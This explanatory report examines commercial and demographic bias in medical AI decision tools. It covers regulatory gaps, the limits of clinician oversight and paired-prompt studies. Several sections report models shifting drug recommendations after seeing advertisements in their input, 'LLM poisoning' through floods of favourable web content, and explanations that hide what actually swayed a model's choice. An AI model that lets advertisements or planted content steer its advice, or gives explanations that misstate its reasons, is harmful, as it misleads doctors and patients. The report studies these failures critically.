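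The FDA and the nondiscrimination rule don't fill the gap very well either. Many tools inside record systems fall outside FDA device regulation. The nondiscrimination rule does apply to them, but it places the duty on the hospital, which often can't know a tool's inputs or training data unless the developer discloses them. HTI-5 removes the developer's duty to disclose this information but leaves the hospital's duty in place.

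Hospitals can still ask developers for the 31 attributes, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to write these into purchase contracts and require them again with each update. A large hospital group can insist on such terms from a smaller developer, but a rural clinic will more often have to take the contract it is offered. Epic has promised to keep publishing its documentation voluntarily, according to *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026).

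### One option or several

The FDA's rules bear on bias by affecting how many options the clinician sees. Under the third of the agency's four criteria, software falls outside device regulation only if it supports or provides "recommendations" to a health professional. In 2022 the FDA emphasized the plural and expected a list of options. It often regarded a single answer as closer to a definitive diagnosis, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

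Listing options was sensible because it at least keeps more than one possibility in front of doctors. But the artificial choices that critics complained about gave doctors no real alternative and may have led them to ignore everything below the first option.

Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. US agencies call this enforcement discretion. Covington gives the example of software that recommends a specific approved drug based on the patient's symptoms and history. Another example is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and adds one diagnostic recommendation, provided it does not analyse the image itself.

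Law firms differ on how big a change this is. *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026) describes it as a reversal of the agency's earlier position. Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Software with a single output may therefore still legally be a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the rules against it without a new law.

Covington notes that the guidance does not define when only one option is appropriate, and National Law Review criticizes it for not explaining how the FDA will judge this. In practice the developer decides first. Clinical guidelines will sometimes settle the question, but often several treatments are reasonable and the choice depends on cost, side effects or what the patient wants. A developer with a commercial interest in one of those treatments has a motive to call it the only appropriate option.

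Two blood thinners are appropriate for Ruth Hale, so software that showed only one would not qualify for the FDA's leniency. Software that listed both would avoid this problem, even if it always put the same company's drug first.

### The order of a list

The FDA's four criteria, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the nondiscrimination rule and the advice from professional bodies do not mention how software should rank options. The training organisation CITI Program includes "prioritized lists" among the outputs that the FDA accepts. This allows a developer to rank options but sets no standard for doing so.

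Some rules could expose a bad ranking indirectly. The FDA recommends that developers describe their software's method, and a truthful description would include how the software orders its results. If a program also supplies the studies behind its ranking, as the cancer program in the FDA's examples does, a doctor who reads them will notice when a drug with weak evidence comes first.

The studies for Ruth Hale's two blood thinners would support either one, so the software needs some way to break the tie. It could list them by price, alphabetically, or with a paying company's drug first. Each method might produce the same list, and then nobody could tell from the list which one was used. Alphabetical order would favour the same company every time the two drugs tied. Random order would not, and it would be easy to check from a year of records, but no regulator requires it.

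If a hospital knew who funded a tool, it would at least know where to look for commercial influence. The FDA's recommended disclosures do not include who paid for the software. The disclosure rule for record systems does, but only until 28 December. Nonalgorithmic warns that after that, a health system will learn who paid for a tool only if it asks.

Drug companies can also supply decision-support software or pay someone else to supply it. The FDA guidance expressly does not cover the labelling requirements for such software. Those requirements are separate from whether the software is a device, so a company's tool could meet all four criteria for non-device software and still have to comply with them.

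### Anti-kickback law

The main US law against paying for recommendations is the federal Anti-Kickback Statute. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for buying, ordering or recommending something that a federal health programme, such as Medicare, pays for. Prosecutors have already applied it to decision-support software, in a case against Practice Fusion, a records company that took money from an opioid maker in exchange for showing doctors an alert.

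If a drug company secretly paid for first place on Ruth Hale's list, prosecutors could use this law, but they would need evidence of the payment and its purpose. Neither appears on the doctor's screen, and the list would look the same if the hospital had left the supplier's default order unchanged. The law therefore doesn't help a clinician detect a paid ranking.

It is hard to apply to biases that nobody paid for. Some tests have found that a language model can favour a drug because an advertisement for it was in the text the model processed. In such a case, the drug company may have paid only for the advertisement, and the software company may not know that the advertisement changed the answers. It would be hard to prove that either company meant to pay for a recommendation.

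Financial pressure can also favour less treatment, and public programmes sometimes create it openly. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to screen requests for approval of treatment, and pays the companies that run it partly from the savings on denials. The software works for the payer rather than the treating doctor, but the conflict of interest is similar. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and review of the rest by human clinicians raised the total to 84%, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This shows how much human review changed the results, but it doesn't prove that the payment biased the software, which may just have been passing on the harder cases. The figures are public only because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights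 group, sued to get them.

### Free tools and drug advertisements

The commercial interest is easy to see in free tools that carry drug advertisements, such as OpenEvidence. Drug advertisements have long funded medical journals, but a cardiologist may see a journal advertisement weeks before she next prescribes the drug. A tool that answers clinical questions can show her one while she is deciding what to give a particular patient.

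In an article on whether physicians are "easy prey", EBSCO objects to drug advertisements shown while a doctor waits for an AI answer. It compares them to the company-sponsored lunches and branded pens that medicine has largely given up. It also points to advertisements in tools that doctors use to earn continuing education credit. Medical journal editors have a rule against selling an advertisement to run next to an article on the same product, and EBSCO argues that some AI tools now sell advertisements this way.

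The article ends by telling doctors to avoid tools with drug advertisements because they "have other choices". One of those choices is DynaMed, which EBSCO sells by subscription, so free competitors directly threaten its business. The journal editors' rule is still a fair standard no matter who cites it, but EBSCO's advice to change products deserves the same suspicion as any other advertisement.

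Vendors reply that advertising widens access and does not affect the answers. The point about access is serious, because a doctor in a small practice may have no hospital to pay for a subscription. Her alternative to a free tool could be an ordinary web search, which also has advertisements.

The claim that advertisements do not influence the answers is harder to assess from outside. OpenAI makes this claim about ChatGPT, where the company began testing advertisements in February 2026 for US users on its free and cheapest plans. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, report the company's position that the advertisements are clearly labelled, are separate from the answers and do not influence them, and that advertisers do not receive users' conversations. An outside group could test the claim by putting the same clinical questions to a tool with and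 without the advertisements. None of the rules on bias or disclosure requires a vendor to run such a test or publish the result.

Even if the claim is true, it covers only one way an advertisement can work. Drug companies pay to reach doctors because they expect doctors to respond. An advertisement for one of two blood thinners could still change which drug Ruth Hale gets, even if the answer next to it lists both fairly.

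In JAMA in June 2026, Singh and Mello proposed how these tools should separate advertisements from answers, how they should label advertisements, and how advertisers may target them. Separation looks the most important of the three for the answers themselves, and it needs to cover the model's input as well as the screen. A box around an advertisement helps the doctor tell it from the answer, but the advertisement can still influence the model if its text is in the input. A stricter rule would keep advertisements out of the input altogether, though only someone with access to the system could confirm that a vendor had done so.

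Labels address a different risk, which is that a doctor might mistake promotion for evidence. They are cheap and easy to check, but they do little to reduce the influence of an advertisement the doctor recognises, and nothing to correct an answer that commercial influence has already shifted.

Limits on targeting would make advertising in the tools more like advertising in journals. If a vendor could not sell space according to the question a doctor types, Hale's doctor might see an advertisement for an eczema cream while reading about blood clots. That advertisement would be far less likely to affect her choice, so the space would be worth less to drug companies. Vendors that depend on this income would have to find other money or start charging. The limits therefore conflict with the vendors' argument about access.

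Companies may be able to influence language models without buying advertisements. Crossman and colleagues warn of "LLM poisoning", in which someone floods the internet with favourable articles and reviews so that language models repeat the message as if it were a consensus. Their article is a commentary by doctors with an interest in eye care, and it does not document a case in which this changed a prescription. But a language model can merge its sources into one confident answer, while a search engine shows them side by side. Rules on separating, labelling and targeting advertisements would not help a doctor who received such an answer, because it would contain no advertisement.

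## What a clinician's check can catch in principle

A doctor can compare a recommendation with the patient in front of her, but she can't see a vendor's advertising contracts or the patient records behind a risk score. The number of errors she catches this way depends on her working conditions, and whether the comparison does more good than harm can partly be calculated.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

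*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that a reviewer can do this reliably only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and the paper does not try to settle how much is enough.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Ruth Hale's doctor has it if she can reject "pneumonia" and order a lung scan. The paper warns about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to work but change nothing. Something similar can happen in a clinic when software sorts scans by urgency and puts Hale's last. The radiologist can disagree with the ranking only on reaching her scan, when it has already been delayed. Doctors also have little power over the tool itself, so Hale's doctor can correct today's output, but the next patient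 may get the same error.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide this into steps. The information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Hale's knee operation is in her notes, but a doctor with five minutes may not open them. Some information isn't available at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a clinician cannot inspect the training data or independently detect drift, a gradual mismatch between a model and its current patients.

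Self-control covers choosing a course of action and following it through, which includes staying focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues say that people can lose it through severe lack of sleep or through work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A night shift spent clicking through alerts can involve both. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely makes mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also say that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is reliable, so telling doctors to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve the problem.

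Even a doctor who wants her patients to do well may not meet the condition of fitting intentions. She is supposed to check the tool, but she also uses it to get through her work, and those roles can conflict. Hale's doctor has a full waiting room, and accepting the output is quicker. If she expects to have to justify an override in writing, she may accept advice she doubts, and fear of legal blame can add to that pressure.

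Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, if a hospital assigns the check to a doctor who has no time to read the notes, she is not morally responsible for missing what they contain, whatever the hospital's policy is. They caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets out four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Staffing, training and software design, over which a doctor has very little control, largely determine whether all four are met.

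### Two yardsticks of success

A clinic could meet these conditions and still benefit little from checking. The EU's data protection supervisor calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Measuring that impact requires a comparison, and there are two obvious ones.

A clinician using the tool can be compared with the tool alone or with the clinician alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call it synergy when the combination is more accurate than either alone. If a tool saves time, a hospital might accept less than synergy, as long as doctors do at least as well with the tool as without it.

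Comparing clinicians who use the tool with clinicians working alone helps a hospital decide whether to have the tool. A comparison with the tool alone shows whether the clinician's check improves the results, since a doctor can also get good results by accepting every recommendation from an accurate tool.

Suppose a doctor forms her own view on a yes-or-no decision, then sees the tool's answer, and keeps her answer whenever they agree. Her final decisions can differ from the tool's only where she and the tool disagree. She is more accurate than the tool alone if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. She is more accurate than she would be unaided if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces by switching to the tool's answer.

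*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that gains were more likely in open-ended content creation than in decision tasks.

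Newer models are stronger than the AI in those experiments, so there are probably now more tasks where adding a person lowers accuracy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning. This contradicts what the field calls its fundamental theorem, that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. The article also cautions that many participants had never used advanced generative AI, and that such studies do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

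### A worked example: scattered errors

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A clinician reviews them all and overturns 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She corrects 30 errors and leaves 20, but she also adds about 48 by overturning some of the 950 right recommendations. That makes about 68 errors in total, compared with 50 if she had accepted every recommendation.

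Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a clinician overturns 30 of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Her review corrects 30 errors but adds about 48. She is 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but there are 19 times as many right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if she overturns fewer than 30 of the 950 right recommendations, or about 3.2%. In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate and *h* is the share of errors the clinician overturns, the share of right recommendations she overturns must be below *h* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

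If the doctor would have made 100 errors without the tool, making 68 with it is still a large improvement. The hospital could then truthfully report that the tool had reduced errors, even though her overrides led to more errors than the tool would have made alone.

The calculation assumes that every override turns a wrong outcome right or a right one wrong. That fits a choice such as whether to order a scan, but it fits a diagnosis less well, because Hale's doctor could reject pneumonia and settle on asthma, which would also be wrong. If only half of the clinician's overrides of wrong advice led to the right answer, the limit would fall from 3.2% to about 1.6%. On the other hand, a doctor who rejects the recommended blood thinner for another suitable one does no harm.

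The example also gives every error equal weight. If the tool's errors are missed blood clots and the clinician's are unnecessary scans, finding 30 clots could justify 48 scans. The review's benefit equals its harm when correcting one error does about 1.6 times as much good as adding one does harm. An override may do less harm if it leads to a second opinion or another test rather than straight to a different treatment.

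### Why more suspicion is not always better

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse checking. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. A count of caught errors mixes the two, because a doctor who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors without getting any better at recognising them.

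*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends scoring false alarms as well as hits, because clinicians can score better on a test that counts only hits just by being more suspicious. It gives the usual formula for sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The clinician in the example has a *d′* of about 1.9.

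Suppose the clinician keeps the same sensitivity but requires much stronger evidence before overriding a recommendation. In the standard version of the model, she does best by overturning only about 27% of the wrong recommendations and 0.6% of the right ones. She then corrects about 14 errors, fewer than half as many as before, and adds about 6. The total falls from 50 to 42, which is a better result than when she required less evidence.

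Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a related limit in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the person and the algorithm are both calibrated, meaning that when either gives a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as taking the average or following the more confident one, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only exceptions are rules that always follow the same one unless the other is certain.

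A doctor can therefore safely override an obvious error, but only if she is never wrong when she feels that certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because she may be right in 95% of all the cases where she feels that confident but much less often in those where the tool disagrees with her. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that checking usually fails. Peng and colleagues also identify collecting data on who was right when the person and the algorithm disagreed as a solution. A hospital can collect these data far more easily than a single doctor.

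### Better tools are harder to check

As a tool makes fewer errors, the clinician can make fewer mistakes before her check stops reducing errors overall. The table assumes she overturns 60% of the wrong recommendations at every tool error rate.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Share of right recommendations she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 15% |
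| 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

The 60% may not hold either, because the errors that remain in a better tool can be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter face-recognition settings produced fewer false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to detect. Even so, untrained reviewers detected about 80% of the false matches at the strictest setting, which the paper counts in favour of human review. But it reports their *d′* as only about 1, which by the formula above would mean they also rejected roughly two in five correct matches.

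Campagner and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call the "dominance trap", in seven clinical case studies. When the algorithm was much more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians intervened less to correct it, and the two together could fail to outperform the algorithm alone.

### A worked example: systematic bias

Suppose several drugs are reasonable for a group of comparable patients, and an unbiased tool is known to recommend one of them 35% of the time. The hospital's tool recommends it 47.6% of the time (both rates come from a test of AI models' drug choices). Among ten patients, the hospital's tool would recommend the drug about five times instead of three or four, and a doctor could not tell that difference from chance.

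Detecting the shift takes about 116 cases. This is the usual sample-size calculation for comparing an observed rate with a known one, with two-sided significance of 5% and power of 80%:

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.476 × 0.524)]² / (0.476 − 0.35)² ≈ 116

The 5% is the risk of a false alarm if the tool is unbiased, and the 80% is the chance of detecting a shift of this size if it is real. Over 116 cases, an unbiased tool would recommend the drug about 41 times and the biased one about 55 times.

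A doctor who sees two such patients a month would have to keep count for almost five years to have enough cases. A hospital with 50 such doctors would have enough in about five weeks. These estimates are optimistic because hospitals rarely know the unbiased rate. If the hospital had to estimate it from a comparison group, it would need about 240 patients in each group. Detecting a shift half as large would take about 460 cases even if the hospital knew the unbiased rate.

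Even if the doctor suspected a bias towards the drug, she couldn't correct it by overriding recommendations. Each one is medically reasonable, so she can't tell which to reject, and rejecting them all would bias her prescribing against the drug.

Detecting bias against a group of patients also requires a standard of fairness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses a hiring tool that selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the example developer's standard, yet selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The paper also raises the question of whether the organisation using the tool would be bound by the developer's standard, which a doctor can't settle during a clinic.

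Gaube and colleagues assign this work to a separate layer of oversight. In their example of software that reads head scans, the radiologist corrects individual outputs. Senior radiologists and safety staff review the combined records for problems such as bias against particular patient groups, and can restrict or suspend the tool. They need records of both what the software recommended and how clinicians responded.

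### The case against relying on the clinician

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in The BMJ that relying on a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably detect and correct the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients. They also point out that the same safeguard has to cover very different products: risk scores that hospitals often develop themselves, regulated image readers, and general-purpose language models that nobody regulates as medical devices. The example of scattered errors supports their argument, since a conscientious doctor who catches most errors can still introduce more new errors than she removes.

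Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, accepts in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that some oversight can take place at national level and some in hospitals, but objects that much of it still falls to individual clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts one of his examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to use features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one of its outputs would have had little reason to suspect this.

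Price also argues that a clinician may not be available to check the tool. In an interview with Michigan Law, he describes a tool that does work that once required an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer, the tool is useless in places without one, which are the places that need it most.

As long as clinicians remain in the loop, he wants hospitals to tell them exactly what their job is, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from verifying its accuracy. He also wants someone to monitor how well the clinician and the tool perform together. In the longer term, he wants developers to test tools with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of their outputs once the tools are in use.

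In a Lancet Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, which makes oversight "symbolic rather than substantive" (quoted in HIFA, *Who's really in the loop?*, 2026).

Price's remedies suit the errors that clinicians are worst at finding. An audit of a random sample could reveal the drug bias in the example, and testing at several hospitals could have exposed the pneumonia algorithm's flaw. But these remedies require money and expertise, which Price acknowledges many smaller hospitals lack. A good average result would also be little help to a patient if the software's input leaves out the most important fact about them.

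### What clinicians know that the tool lacks

Such patients provide the best argument for keeping the clinician. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that statistical formulas often predict better than experts, made an exception for what he called "broken leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Ruth Hale's knee operation is a similar case if the software doesn't process it. Because her doctor knows about the operation, the doctor can judge her case better than a tool that is more accurate on average.

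Defenders of the clinician's role often make the point more generally. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* cites clinicians' situational awareness and experience as reasons why AI cannot currently replace them. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told one critic that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition. Intuition is the weaker part of that reply, because a colleague can't check an unexplained feeling that the tool is wrong as they could check a fact like Hale's operation. Overriding the tool on such a feeling may spoil a correct recommendation.

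The argument also requires clinicians to recognise when their own information matters, and they may not. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insights were more valuable and too little when those insights were less valuable.

A second judgement is also not always independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If a doctor and a language model have both learned from guidelines that overlook a patient group, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look reassuring. Campagner and colleagues found that synergy is still possible despite automation bias, as long as the person's and the AI's errors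 are sufficiently unrelated. A doctor who examines Hale's leg before reading the output is more likely to meet that condition than one who rereads the data the software has already processed.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a division of labour that fits these strengths. Developers would document a tool's limits and validate updates, hospitals would test and monitor it locally, and clinicians would interpret its output in light of the individual patient. Hale's doctor would only have to judge whether the pneumonia tool had missed something about Hale, not whether it is accurate in general.

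## Tests of whether AI tools favour a product or a patient group

Researchers can test a model for bias by giving it the same case twice, with one change that should make no difference, and repeating this thousands of times. A doctor at the bedside, by contrast, would need about 116 comparable patients to notice a moderate lean towards one drug (see the calculation above), and she would also have to know how often an unbiased tool recommends it. A paired test supplies enough cases, and the two versions of each case provide the comparison. No clinician takes part, so these tests measure the advice a doctor would receive but not how she would act on it.

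### The advertisement study

In November 2026, Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of commercial influence in The Lancet Digital Health. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, with or without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case. The two versions were otherwise identical. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a summary by the Swiss doctor Jean Gabriel Jeannot. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

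The models recommended the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. If the advertisement never caused a model to switch away from the drug, it was responsible for about a quarter of the recommendations for that drug. A doctor reading one of these recommendations can't tell whether the advertisement caused it.

The effect varied widely around the average. In four combinations, the advertisement raised the advertised drug's share of choices from 0% to 100%. Jeannot gives the example of dapagliflozin for heart failure, where this happened with two models. A doctor using either model would have seen dapagliflozin recommended every time, and could easily have mistaken this for a firm guideline.

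The effect also varied by developer. All three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, while Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. Language models therefore don't always respond to advertisements, although the test can't show what Anthropic did differently. Because of this variation, a hospital can't assume that the 12.6-point average applies to the model it uses. The researchers tested the versions available in February 2026, and the developers have since released newer ones that may be more or less susceptible.

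Readers would have seen little sign of the advertisement's influence in the answers. Shryock reports that models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text responses, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change. When they chose the promoted drug, their explanations repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% when they chose something else. The advertisement's influence does not account for all of that gap, because anyone who recommends a drug will mention its benefits, and the advertisement lists the same ones.

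The shift was mostly among clinically appropriate drugs, so it is hard to notice. A hospital that checked the answers against treatment guidelines would pass them with or without the advertisement.

The study's advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly worse drugs, so the immediate harm to a patient might be small or nonexistent. The harm would fall more on whoever pays for the drugs and on competition between them.

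The setup also favoured the advertiser. The researchers put the advertisement's text directly into the model's input, whereas OpenAI says that ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers. If a vendor keeps the two apart, this experiment doesn't describe its product. Each conversation contained one advertisement and one question, and the researchers did not test specialised medical tools, so the result doesn't measure OpenEvidence. The effect also may not be hard to remove. In a separate test of general sponsored recommendations, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short instruction from the user eliminated them in all twelve models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful.

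### Brands that models favour without an advertisement

Models can converge on one company's product even when no advertisement is present. In a study published in Nature Health in October 2026, Sato, Ueda and colleagues tested five models on more than 177,000 invented patients. Each scenario specified the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to pick a product containing it. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and MedGemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4. They gave about 880,000 answers in total, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work.

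Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, yet a single product received 97.5% of first choices on average. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that most of the favourites were brand-name drugs that ranked high in Google searches or had their own Wikipedia page. *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* (Pace, 2026) reports that the models tended to neglect the products doctors prescribe most, so popularity with doctors doesn't explain the pattern. It also reports that the models tended to neglect recently approved products and sometimes recommended products no longer on sale.

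A doctor should spot a discontinued product, and if she doesn't, the pharmacist will. An expensive brand is easier to miss because it contains the drug she asked for. In a simulation, replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices added $55.6 million a year to the cost of the prescriptions analysed, roughly eleven times the original total. The real increase would probably be much smaller in the US, where pharmacists often substitute a generic for a brand. Telling the models to prefer cheaper products helped somewhat, but their choices stayed concentrated on a few products.

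The link with Google and Wikipedia is a correlation. Marketing may have made some brands more prominent online, and therefore in the training text, but a drug that was first on the market also has more written about it for reasons other than marketing. Either could happen without anyone paying the AI companies.

Mental-health advice is similarly concentrated on a few products. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 19 cases to 41 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than those in the advertisement study. They wrote each case three ways: as a clinician describing a patient, as a relative describing a loved one, and as a person describing themselves. When asked about apps, the models recommended two commercial products, Headspace and Calm, for every case. One of the two came first in 7 of the 19 cases,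 mostly where no app exists for the specific condition.

Two of the cases described people who probably needed no treatment, one under ordinary stress and one whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. When the models were asked an open question about what they would recommend for the stressed person, 6.5% of answers named Headspace. That rose to 84% when they were asked whether they would recommend any apps, although they could have answered "no". When 29 of the models rated digital options for the same person on a scale from −3 to +3, Headspace scored 2.2 and using no digital intervention scored more than 2.6, so by the models' own ratings "none" was usually the better answer to the question about apps.

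Flathers and colleagues also counted how often answers used brand names. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 17% of those to clinicians and 35% of those to patients used the brand name Zoloft, alone or beside the generic. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole, sold as Abilify, the figures were 13% and 37%. Clinicians therefore mostly get the generic name, which doesn't steer them to a manufacturer. The stimulant lisdexamfetamine was an exception, as clinicians got the brand name Vyvanse 67% of the time. The study can't distinguish the effect of marketing from the simpler explanation that the models use the names patients are likely to know.

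### The order of options

If software gives a model a list of drugs to choose from, the order of the list may affect which one it picks. In the closest test in healthcare, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models to pick one of five invented family doctors. The doctors' ratings, fees, experience, names and positions in the list all varied at random, so any advantage for the doctor listed first came from position alone.

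Listing a doctor first raised the doctor's chance of being picked by about as much as cutting the visit fee by $11. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered that chance by 20 percentage points, so being listed first added roughly 2 points. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31 points, so a highly rated doctor at the bottom of the list still did well.

Two points is a small effect beside the 12.6 points in the advertisement study, but the effect could well be larger for Ruth Hale's two blood thinners. They are equally good for her, so a model choosing between them would have no rating or fee to outweigh the order. This test did not measure that situation. The results also may not carry over to the models doctors use now, because six of the seven models tested were small enough to run on an ordinary computer and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

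Researchers who test models tend to treat the order of the options as a known source of error. Flathers and colleagues, for example, shuffled their list of treatments each time they asked a model to rate them. A hospital could shuffle the options it gives to any tool that chooses from a list and check whether the tool's first choice changes.

Asking the model to explain its recommendation is less useful. Jeannot advises doctors to ask what alternatives exist and why the model favoured one, and to distrust a preference with no clinical reason behind it. The alternatives are useful to know, but the model's reasons may not reveal what influenced its choice. In the test of invented doctors, names that suggested a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor, raised the chance of selection by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but gender or ethnicity appeared in no more than 0.03% of the models'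 explanations. Likewise, a model influenced by a drug advertisement can produce a good clinical reason for choosing the drug.

### Race, income and housing

The largest test of bias between patients is a 2025 study in Nature Medicine. Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that, across more than 1.7 million answers, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

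All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them. The bias sometimes meant more care rather than less. Unnecessary invasive procedures also harm patients, and a doctor watching only for undertreatment would miss them.

Three Chinese models gave advice that varied with patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, according to *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. One, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication and suggested more transfers for patients without insurance.

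A more recent test of pain treatment produced contrary evidence. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models pain cases in which only the patient's race and sex changed. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Some versions of the cases stated race and sex, and others implied them only through a name, in case an explicit label made the models more careful. In the larger of the two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale.

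The result for opioids is weaker. The smaller study found no difference, but it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

The same data show a much larger gap between models. The white male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The serving software and prompt format also varied, so the models may not account for the whole gap. Still, the choice of tool could affect a patient's opioid dose far more than race does in this test, and a doctor who uses only one tool would not see the difference.

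Part of the disagreement between studies may come from random variation, because a model can give a different answer when it receives the same prompt again. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical AI agent changed its answer in 8.7% of repeated pairs overall and in 17.9% of those that tested its caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Their own earlier audit of emergency triage had found that changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five commercial models. Random variation could explain a rate near the bottom of that range but is less likely to explain 43.8%. The models and tasks differed, so subtracting one rate from the other would not measure the effect of gender.

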